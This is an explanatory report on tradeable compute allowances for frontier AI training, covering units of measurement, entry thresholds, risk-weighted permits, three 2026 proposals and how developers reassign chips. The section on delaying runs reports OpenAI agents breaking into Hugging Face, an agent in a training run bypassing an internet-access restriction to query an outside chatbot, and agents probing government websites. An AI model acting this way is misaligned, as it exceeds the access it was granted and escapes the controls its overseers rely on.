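# Tradeable compute allowances for frontier AI training and how quickly developers can respond to their price

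## What a tradeable compute allowance is and who has proposed one

A tradeable compute allowance is a permit to use a set amount of computing to train large AI models. A regulator caps the total computing that developers may use over a period, issues allowances for that amount, and lets developers buy and sell them. A developer that wants to train a bigger model than its allowances cover has to buy some from another developer, which then has to train less. The idea comes from emissions trading, in which power stations and factories hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they release.

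Computing appeals to regulators because they can count it. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone can copy, whereas AI chips are physical objects that come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026), adds that cloud companies already meter, log and bill customers' hours on each chip.

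### Counting compute

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that AI chips use. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, to improve its outputs, and training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

Both quantities are enormous. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put the training compute of the largest models close to 10²⁷ FLOP, a one followed by 27 zeros. For inference they start from a single query, which takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters. At the 2.5 billion prompts a day that they attribute to OpenAI, this comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, which they round up to 10²⁷. On those assumptions a year of serving customers takes about as much computing as one very large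 training run. (Models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer would push the inference figure up.)

The total FLOP a developer gets from its chips depends on how long it runs them. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a round figure for illustration, a developer that runs 100,000 chips for 100 days gets about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Running them for a full year gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

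A regulator can therefore cap the compute used in a period, the number of installed chips, or the production of new chips. A cap on use might allow this developer 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of covered training a year, a little under half of what its chips could do. The developer would keep its chips and could use them for the rest of the year to serve customers or do other work outside the cap. A cap on installed chips limits training and inference together, and setting it below the present stock would require somebody to switch chips off. A cap on the production of new chips leaves the present stock alone and slows its growth.

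### What trade saves

In an invented example, two developers each used 50 units of compute last year. The regulator issues 80 allowances, 40 to each, so each developer has to cut 10 units. Developer A can drop low-value experiments, so it loses $1 million per unit it cuts. Developer B is halfway through a model that its customers are waiting for, so it loses $3 million per unit. If they cannot trade, A loses $10 million and B loses $30 million, a total of $40 million.

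If the two can trade, A cuts 20 units instead of 10 and sells its 10 spare allowances to B, which keeps using 50 units. Total use stays at the cap of 80 units, but the total loss is now 20 × $1 million, or $20 million, which is $20 million less than without trade.

The price of an allowance only determines how A and B split the saving. At $2 million each, B pays A $20 million instead of losing $30 million without the trade. A's $20 million from B covers the $20 million it loses on its cuts, whereas without the trade it would have lost $10 million. Both come out $10 million ahead, and any price between $1 million and $3 million leaves both better off than no trade.

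The saving comes entirely from the difference between the two developers' costs, so trade would save nothing if both lost $3 million a unit. It also depends on A being able to give up 20 units at $1 million each. In practice, the first cuts are usually cheap and later ones more expensive, so the two would trade only until the next unit cost them the same, and the saving would be smaller.

An allowance gives a developer the right to compute but not the chips to do it with, a limitation that matters more for computing than for carbon. B could use its purchased allowances at once because it already had the machines for 50 units. To grow to 60, it would also have needed machines for the extra 10.

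### Elasticity, taxes and limits on single runs

The allowance price depends on how readily developers reduce their computing when it costs more. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 per cent price rise reduces use by about 5 per cent.

Suppose an hour on a chip rents for $2 and the regulator wants to cut covered training by a fifth. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, the full price of an hour must rise by a factor of (1/0.8)^(1/ε). The allowance price is the full price minus the rent. If the rent stays at $2, the results are as follows.

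| Elasticity of demand | Full price of a chip-hour | Allowance price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.24 | $0.24 |
| 0.5 | $3.13 | $1.13 |
| 0.1 | $18.63 | $16.63 |

These calculations use no evidence about real developers, but they show why the speed of adjustment matters so much. In the short run, while the hardware stock cannot change, a developer may have few ways to respond, and a low elasticity would mean a very high price for the same cut. In the long run, it can redesign its training methods and change its plans for new data centres, so the price needed for that cut might fall from very high in the first month to modest after three years.

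Unlike a cap, a tax fixes what developers pay rather than how much they train, so not knowing the elasticity leaves the amount of training uncertain instead of the price. A regulator that believes the elasticity is 0.5 might charge $1.13 per chip-hour, expecting training to fall by a fifth. If the elasticity is really 0.1, training falls by about 4 per cent. Some AI taxes would not apply directly to training. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a "token tax", a surcharge on inference at the point of sale, to protect government revenue as machines replace taxed labour.

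Credit programmes resemble cap-and-trade but have no cap. The regulator sets a baseline, companies that stay below it earn credits, and companies above it have to buy them. Bornstein and Bedi point out that every new company that stays below the baseline also earns credits, so the total can keep rising in a growing industry.

A fixed limit on the size of each training run does not cap total compute. If no run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer can still do as many smaller runs as it likes, and there are no allowances to trade. A tradeable cap limits the total, but one developer could buy half of all the allowances and use them to train a single model. A regulator worried mainly about the most capable single system would want a limit on each run as well, or perhaps instead.

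### Three proposals from 2026

Three proposals apply cap-and-trade to AI. Christoph's caps large training runs. Bornstein and Bedi's, published in January and revised in May, caps inference. The third, part of AI Futures Project's July scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, caps the building of computing hardware and robots. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) quote the scenario's text on permits in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*.

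| Proposal | What the cap limits | Unit | How companies first get allowances | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute in "high-stakes" training runs over a period | Compute, weighted by risk | Auction | Safer development |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Inference for consumers over a year | Electrical power | Free of charge | Lower emissions and an opening for smaller companies |
| Plan A, as Growiec and colleagues quote it | Production of computing hardware and robots | Items built | Auction | A slower, monitored path to advanced AI |

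Christoph's scheme is the closest to the definition at the start of this section. The regulator uses compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability to decide which runs are high-stakes, then caps the compute available for them. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with better assessments need fewer permits for a given run. Random audits and rising penalties are meant to make compliance cheaper than evasion. Auction revenue could pay for auditing and evaluation in countries that have little of either.

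Christoph's short article gives no figure for the threshold, the cap or the likely price. Its main evidence is the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Christoph writes that the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47 per cent, but that fall had many causes, so the figure does not show how much the cap achieved. He acknowledges that compute is not itself a harm, that developers may split their work to stay under the threshold, and that monitoring could become a tool for state surveillance of private research.

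Bornstein and Bedi leave out training because they fear that a blanket cap on computing for AI development would be unrealistic and would damage leading research. They also see inference as the better target because researchers attribute an outsized share of AI's emissions to it and companies such as OpenAI earn most of their revenue from it. Small, efficient companies would receive more allowances than they need and could sell the surplus to larger, less efficient rivals. The allowances would be free because Bornstein and Bedi fear "AI leakage", in which companies move to countries where they would not have to pay.

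Their reasons hang together if the aims are cleaner and more open AI. For a regulator who wants to slow frontier training they point the other way. While the hardware stock is fixed, a chip that an inference cap leaves idle is a chip that its owner can put to training, which needs no allowance. The cap is also softer than the name suggests, since each company's free allocation follows its own use of FLOP and the total can grow along with the industry. (Their proof that companies would compute less rests on a simple model of demand in which the allowance price is simply given.)

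### Plan A's permits

Plan A is a year-by-year story that AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

The permits depend on extensive prior inspection. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips (98.5 per cent of them, on the project's estimate) and move them into data centres that each side may audit.

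On top of this, the countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and cap what it may build. Companies bid for permits to produce robots or computing hardware, and the winners may resell their permits. The state pays the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

In the scenario, production can grow at most fourfold a year. For 2032 it assumes an American cap of 80 million robots and computing hardware equal to five billion H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022), with a robot permit costing about $200,000. At that price, permits for all 80 million robots would cost $16 trillion. These figures are assumptions about an imagined economy that grows by more than 80 per cent a year, so they are no guide to what a permit would cost today. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describe the limit as one doubling of growth a year.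 They seem to mean the economy as a whole, in which case the two figures are compatible.

The cap of fourfold annual growth is generous, since three years at that rate would multiply annual production by 64. It limits production in the scenario because robots and advanced AI could otherwise build factories even faster. It never requires anyone to turn off an installed chip. The permit price would affect decisions to build, and a developer with a full data centre could keep training as before unless the plan's other rules prevented it.

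Growiec and colleagues compare the arrangement to a tax on robots and computing hardware that pays for a universal basic income. A narrow group keeps ownership, and only the proceeds are shared more widely. They think permits are harder to evade than an ordinary tax, especially in closely watched zones, because a company has to buy the permit before it builds. However, their framework does not include uncertainty about demand, and that uncertainty is what makes a cap different from a tax.

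### Objections to Plan A

Tom Davidson objects to the growth that the permits allow. If the agreement collapses after several years of permitted building, he argues, the race resumes with far more hardware than before and could run much faster than if no one had made an agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* and the forum post *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* both cite this objection under the name "dry tinder".

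The scenario's solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so each would destroy its hardware rather than let the other seize it. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, sets three conditions for building at all: rapid scaling must bring large benefits, and both verification and destruction must be reliable. Permit trading does not ensure that any of these conditions is met.

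The objection applies to Christoph's cap on use as well as to Plan A. The cap would let developers keep buying chips for inference, and if a government repealed it, those chips would be immediately available for training. It is unclear how much the speed of a renewed race matters, though, because the danger also depends on how much researchers have learned by then about keeping AI under control.

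Another difficulty is that governments have to agree on what counts as a robot and how to divide the cap between countries before any company can bid. There is no obvious rule for dividing it. Equal shares per person would cut into China's lead in robots, while shares based on how many robots each country already has would preserve that lead and make the United States likely to refuse.

Mowshowitz lists the charge that control over computing leads to an authoritarian state among the ten most common criticisms. He replies that large problems often come with real downsides and that the plan tries to keep this one small. The scheme mainly covers specialised AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concedes that Plan A might have to extend cap-and-trade to consumer hardware if output looked set to reach about twice its current level, unless manufacturers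 redesigned the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

Critics also find the economic projections much too optimistic. Mowshowitz partly agrees, but thinks the plan could work even with far slower growth. He may be right about the plan, but the 2032 permit price would not hold, because it depends on how much companies in that economy want robots. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the whole scenario implausible, and Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose a plan with such drawbacks.

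### Official rules and earlier markets

None of the three proposals comes from a government. The World Economic Forum, which published Christoph's article, notes that the views are his alone. Bornstein and Bedi cite two official measures as precedents, the European Union's AI Act and a since-revoked 2023 US executive order. Both use FLOP counts to help decide which models need closer monitoring. A developer that crosses one of these thresholds takes on duties, but neither measure sets a shared limit on compute or gives developers allowances they could sell.

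Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, found that permit markets are common in environmental and natural-resource law but rare elsewhere. The exceptions include taxi licences, liquor licences, airport landing slots and tradeable rights to develop land. He adds that governments have adopted few, if any, of the other proposed schemes. Designers of a compute allowance will therefore have to rely mostly on experience from emissions markets, where companies trade the right to release something they would mostly be glad to do without, whereas AI developers want as much computing as they can get.

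## Choosing what one allowance covers

Carbon permits have an obvious unit, the tonne, but compute allowances do not. A regulator could issue allowances for FLOP, chip-hours, installed chips or electricity, and a developer would save money in different ways under each.

### One training run in four units

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software divides text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe two ways to estimate the compute. (The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the study, but the views are those of its outside authors.)

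The parameter method counts arithmetic. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more. The run therefore needs

6 × 200 billion parameters × 40 trillion tokens = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. The formula also omits some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

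The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their running time and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they actually reach. Language-model training usually reaches 20 to 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. An H100 peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the developer runs 20,000 of them for 70 days (6.05 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, the result is

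20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6.05 million ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The same run takes 33.6 million chip-hours. Assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, the run uses about 47 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

| Unit | How a regulator measures it | Example run | What lowers the developer's bill | What leaves the bill unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP used | Model and data size, or chip records | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | A smaller model, less data | Better utilisation, lower precision, faster chips |
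| Chip-hours | Billing and scheduling records | 33.6 million | Anything that finishes the run in less chip time | Chips that draw less power |
| Installed chips | Registers and site inspections | 20,000 | Owning fewer chips, or faster ones | Ending a run early |
| Electricity | Meters | About 47 GWh | Efficient chips and cooling, shorter runs | Using fewer chips for longer, if total energy stays the same |

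Suppose the developer's engineers raise utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent. Each chip-hour then yields 25 per cent more compute, 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 1.44 × 10¹⁸. With chip-hour allowances, the developer can finish the same run using 26.9 million allowances, or use all 33.6 million and train with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With FLOP allowances, the same run still requires allowances for 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer finishes in 56 days and saves two weeks' rent, but its allowances don't permit any more training than before.

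Lower numerical precision has a similar effect. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so at the same utilisation the run would take 16.8 million chip-hours, half the original figure. Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally whatever its precision, because models trained with the same number of FLOP perform almost equally well. Under that rule, switching to 8-bit numbers would not change the FLOP counted for the run, whereas under a cap in chip-hours it would let a developer do twice as much training.

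Erben and colleagues make an exception for BitNet, a model design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations on very short numbers. They suggest that for such models the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16. This conflicts with their own rule, because they derive the figure from the energy each operation uses and not from the number of operations. In a market, the exception would let a developer do the example run with less than 3 per cent of the allowances it would otherwise need.

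For a regulator who wants to limit training, FLOP looks like the best of the four units, because better engineering and faster chips do not loosen the cap. Chip-hours are easier to check, since cloud companies already bill for them. A chip-hour allowance also acts like a rise in chip rental prices, so evidence on how developers respond to more expensive chips would apply to it directly. To convert chip-hours into FLOP, the regulator needs a utilisation figure, which usually comes from the developer. If the developer reports 40 per cent when it achieved 50, it hides a fifth of its compute. Converting every chip-hour at one published rate would avoid that problem, but the allowance would then in effect be measured in chip-hours.

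The other two units, installed chips and electricity, suit other aims. The revoked US executive order of 2023 also set a trigger for data centres with a capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP per second (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). That is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, five times the cluster in the example. If allowances covered installed chips, a developer could not reduce the number it needed by running its chips for fewer hours. Electricity allowances suit a regulator concerned with emissions, and would let a developer do more training with the same number of allowances just by improving its cooling.

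### How exact the count has to be

The two methods agree in the example because of the numbers it uses. Across 23 estimates for real models, Erben and colleagues found that the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose reporting both figures and taking the geometric mean, though the study's annex recommends the harmonic mean. The choice between the two means hardly matters. If the methods gave 4.8 × 10²⁵ and 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the geometric mean would be 5.7 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean 5.6 × 10²⁵.

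The gap between the methods, 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matters more. At the previous section's illustrative price of $1.13 per chip-hour, allowances cost about 78 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Allowances for the whole run would cost about $38 million, and the gap between the methods would be worth $15 million.

Erben and colleagues designed their method for a threshold, where rough figures are good enough. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. Few models are close enough to a threshold for this to change their status. In a market, the same exemption would give the developer up to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP free, worth about $7.5 million.

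### What counts as training

Pretraining, the longest stage, teaches a model to predict text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on narrower material. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces the behavior that scored well. Developers also run experiments, abandon failed runs and use models to write training data.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, count the compute used for everything a developer does to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

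Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that counts an operation if it changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The test works well for estimating how capable one model is. A cap on total training needs a different count, because it is meant to limit all the computing that developers put into better models.

| Activity | Count for one model, by Erben and colleagues' test | Count that would suit a cap on total training |
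|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, including the model's attempts | The same |
| Failed runs | No | Yes |
| Experiments | No | Yes, for developers above the entry threshold |
| Reusable synthetic data | Only the training on it | Writing it as well, once |
| Distillation | Student's training and the teacher's outputs | The same, since the teacher's training has already used allowances |

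A failed run occupies as many chips as a successful one, but Erben and colleagues leave out failed runs because they see these runs as contributing to the field in general. If a developer trains three versions of the example model and releases the best, it has used 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and counting only the released version would require no allowances for two thirds of that. A regulator can prevent this by requiring allowances when the developer uses the compute, whether or not it releases the model.

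In reinforcement learning, generating attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it. A scheme that counted only the compute used to update the parameters would have missed more than 99 per cent of the total. Language model training has also moved in this direction. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining it, whereas training after pretraining made up around a fifth of the compute used for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

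Compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to account for. Suppose a 200-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best trillion. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 8 per cent of the example run. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute, partly because an auditor can rarely tell which model wrote a text, and partly to avoid treating a developer that makes its own data worse than one that buys it. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's recitals. Under a cap, the regulator could charge the compute to whoever generates the data, when they generate it, though data from a country outside the scheme would still not be covered.

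Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the example model teaches a student with 20 billion parameters over 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and running the teacher takes 4 × 10²⁴, for a total of 5.2 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues would count the whole total if the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible token. If the student learns only from the teacher's finished text, their rule for synthetic data would apply and most of the total would not count. An allowance scheme should probably treat both kinds of distillation alike.

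Under the Commission's guidelines, the original model's compute is added to a distilled model's when determining whether the distilled model is general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. This would bring the student's total to 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The addition makes sense for setting legal duties, because a student inherits much of its teacher's ability, but under a cap it would require developers to use allowances twice for the same training.

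### The entry threshold

Checking every small training run would cost more than it is worth, so a scheme needs a threshold below which developers owe nothing. The best-known threshold is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also use 10²³ FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.

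The systemic-risk rules now apply in full. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but the provisions on general-purpose models continue as planned, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which mentions no change to the 10²⁵ figure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to inspect models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

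Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they expect the current one to cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the number was hard to predict. The example run is almost five times the current threshold but less than half the proposed one, so it would need allowances only if the scheme used the current threshold.

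The threshold could also move with the industry, for example by being set at a tenth of the largest known run. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so such a threshold would rise quickly. Each rise would exempt some runs from the scheme. Unless the regulator reduced the cap at the same time, fewer buyers would compete for the same number of allowances and the price would fall.

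Any threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it. Suppose a run above 10²⁵ FLOP needs allowances for all its compute, while a smaller run needs none. Increasing a run from 9.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2 per cent more compute. The extra chip time rents for less than $300,000, but the developer would then owe about $7.9 million for allowances at the illustrative price. A developer whose ideal run is slightly above the threshold would do better to shrink it.

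Charging only for the FLOP above the threshold removes the jump. A developer then owes about $78,000 for the slightly larger run, and allowances covering 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the example run. But if every run has its own exemption, a developer can do five runs of just under 10²⁵ FLOP and owe nothing. Giving each developer one exemption per year would prevent this and make experiments count too. Developers would still have some incentive to keep each run below the threshold as long as other legal duties begin there.

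An allowance scheme also needs a rule for models that one company trains and another modifies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the example model, a third is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another company could therefore add 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, more than the EU's entire systemic-risk threshold, and still be under the one-third limit. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have set a fixed limit for fine-tuning of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is even higher. An allowance scheme would do better to charge for the added compute, whichever company uses it.

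### How well compute tracks capability

Critics object that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Caputo wrote in January 2025 that leading companies had reportedly found their latest large pretraining runs disappointing. They were making progress instead with models that reason for longer before they answer, which uses inference compute. If that continued, Caputo argued, the EU's training compute threshold might miss the source of new capabilities.

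Some evidence for this objection comes from people who favour thresholds. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 per cent on a standard mathematics test after extra training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute. They also accept that compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute roughly every nine months. At that rate, a run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three years' time would match one of about 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

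Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They rely mainly on scaling-law research, which found that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as training compute rises. They also argue that compute is easy to measure and that a regulator can know the figure before training starts. They concede that compute would become less useful if those scaling laws stopped holding. Heim also co-wrote the later Joint Research Centre study, which has the same main title.

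The alternatives to measuring compute also have serious weaknesses. Test scores exist only after training, they vary with the wording of the questions, and a developer can deliberately train a model to score badly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate smaller models, which covers some of what the filter misses.

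This argument is a good defence of thresholds but a weaker one of allowances. If a threshold catches a harmless model, evaluators can examine the model and release its developer from the extra duties. An allowance scheme charges for every FLOP, whether or not the model is dangerous. A cap therefore needs a broader justification, that developers with less compute make slower progress overall. That claim is easier to believe, since Erben and colleagues think that cheaper methods still work best on models with a lot of pretraining. But it doesn't justify charging the same amount for two runs of the same size when one is much more dangerous.

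### Risk-weighted allowances

Christoph proposes a discount for better safeguards, applied through a risk multiplier. A developer owes allowances for its compute multiplied by a number that depends on the evaluators' findings. Christoph gives no figures, so this section uses illustrative values of 0.8 for a well-protected run and 1.5 for a poorly protected one. For simplicity, it also assumes that the developer owes allowances on the whole run.

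| Multiplier | Allowances owed for the example run (FLOP) | Cost at $1.13 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.84 × 10²⁵ | $30 million |
| 1 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | $38 million |
| 1.5 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | $57 million |

A developer facing a multiplier of 1.5 would save about $27 million by qualifying for 0.8 instead, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on safeguards. It has the same reason to spend on lawyers, on choosing a friendly evaluator or on preparing for the test. The incentive would be strongest when developers cannot adjust quickly, because allowances cost most then. At $16.63 per chip-hour, the previous section's price for an elasticity of 0.1, the evaluator's decision on this run would be worth about $390 million.

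The multiplier also means that the cap no longer fixes total FLOP. If the regulator issues allowances for 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developers can use 3.2 × 10²⁶ when every run has a multiplier of 1.5 and 6 × 10²⁶ when every run has 0.8. Training could nearly double without any change in the cap. If the multipliers measured risk accurately, this would be acceptable, since twice as much training at half the risk per FLOP might be no worse. But if multipliers fell only because evaluators became more lenient, the regulator would have loosened the cap without deciding to.

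The regulator could rescale all multipliers so that their average, weighted by compute, stayed at 1. This would fix total FLOP again, but one developer's better assessment would raise every rival's bill, so rivals would have good reason to challenge it. A separate limit on unweighted FLOP would be simpler, but when that limit was binding, a lower multiplier would no longer let the industry as a whole train more.

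Timing is a further difficulty, because at the start of a run evaluators can judge only the developer's plans and safeguards. If tests of the finished model then raised its multiplier from 0.8 to 1.5, the developer would owe another 3.36 × 10²⁵ FLOP of allowances, perhaps at the end of a period when few were for sale. Fixing the multiplier in advance would prevent this, but the multiplier would then not reflect those tests, which are the best evidence about the model.

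Christoph compares the scheme to bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets and faces similar problems of measurement, gaming and enforcement. Unlike bank regulators, who can check their risk weights against long records of loan losses, AI evaluators have no such record for the disasters they most want to prevent. They would therefore struggle to show that a run deserved a multiplier of 1.5 rather than 1.2, a difference of about $11 million on the example run.

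## Reassigning chips that are already installed

When allowances first go on sale, new chips may be months or years away, so for a while a higher allowance price can only change how developers use existing chips. They can postpone a training run, use its chips for other work, get more out of each chip, rent chips to or from someone else, or keep old chips they had planned to scrap.

*AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) compares the output of AI models to electricity because neither can be stored. Chip-hours cannot be stored either, so a developer that has already paid for its chips will look hard for another use before switching them off. Xing also argues that supply barely responds in the short run, since new data centres take 18 to 36 months to build, but does not measure the response.

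### How developers divide their chips

A developer's capacity to reassign chips depends on how it uses them now, and few developers publish this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $2 billion going to inference and $5 billion to research and training. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

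If OpenAI had cut the $5 billion part of its compute spending by a fifth, it would have freed chips worth $1 billion a year, enough to increase its inference by half. It could have made the whole cut in experiments and left its final training runs unchanged. Experiments are the obvious first cut, but a developer that cuts too many will know less about which methods to use in its next big model.

It is less clear that customers would want 50% more inference. If all developers divided their chips like this and customers' elasticity of demand were 1, rent would have to fall from $2 to $1.33 per chip-hour before customers used all the extra chips. Lower rent would also make training cheaper, so the allowance price would have to be higher than in the first section's table, which assumed rent stayed at $2.

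A developer that already uses most of its chips to serve customers would find this easier. If inference took 60 per cent of its compute, moving a fifth of the other 40 per cent to inference would increase inference compute by only 13 per cent. Inference's share of compute may have risen since 2024, but good figures are scarce. Xing credits Epoch AI with an estimate that inference took over 60 per cent of major providers' compute by early 2025, but the reference given dates from 2023, so it cannot support the figure.

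### Delaying a run

A developer can leave a planned run in the queue, or interrupt one that is under way. Training software regularly saves the model's parameters and the other data it needs to resume, so an interrupted run loses only the work done since the last save.

A developer can easily pause a training run, but pausing is expensive if there is no other work for the chips. The previous section's example run used 20,000 H100s for 70 days. Leaving those chips idle for two weeks would waste 6.7 million chip-hours, worth about $13 million at $2 per chip-hour. The pause would save no allowances if the developer still finished the run in the same allowance period.

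Delaying training until the next period makes sense only if the developer expects allowances to be cheaper by then. Each chip-hour of training it delays leaves a chip idle for an hour, which loses $2, so the allowance price has to fall by more than $2 to make up for this. The price can't fall that far from $1.13, but it could from $16.63, the first section's figure for an elasticity of 0.1. The developer would also have to consider what it would lose by releasing its model later.

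OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how fast a large developer can stop training. In July some of its AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

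The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped that run. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that by 25 September OpenAI had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference in which those models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

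So a developer can stop a great deal of training within days if it decides to. The pauses are weak evidence about elasticity, though, because OpenAI stopped the work it considered dangerous, whereas a developer facing a high allowance price would stop the work that was worth least to it. How OpenAI used its chips during the pauses appears to be unreported. The pauses cost much less than the rent on the chips if OpenAI used the chips to serve customers or train smaller models, but if they sat idle, it lost all of that computing time.

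### Moving chips to other work

Moving chips from training to inference is usually easier than the reverse. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results every few seconds, so they need very fast connections. A customer's query needs only the few chips that hold the model. If the software is ready, a developer can split a training cluster into small groups and use them to answer queries within hours or days. Turning servers scattered across several sites into one training cluster requires installing faster networks.

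Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. Generating the model's attempts takes the same kind of computing as inference, so a developer can do much of that work on scattered servers.

A seller of allowances can take its chips off training at once, but a buyer may not be able to start the extra training as quickly. If it plans to use its inference chips, the connections between them may be too slow. It could instead train a smaller model on those chips, or use them for experiments and move its better-connected chips to the main run.

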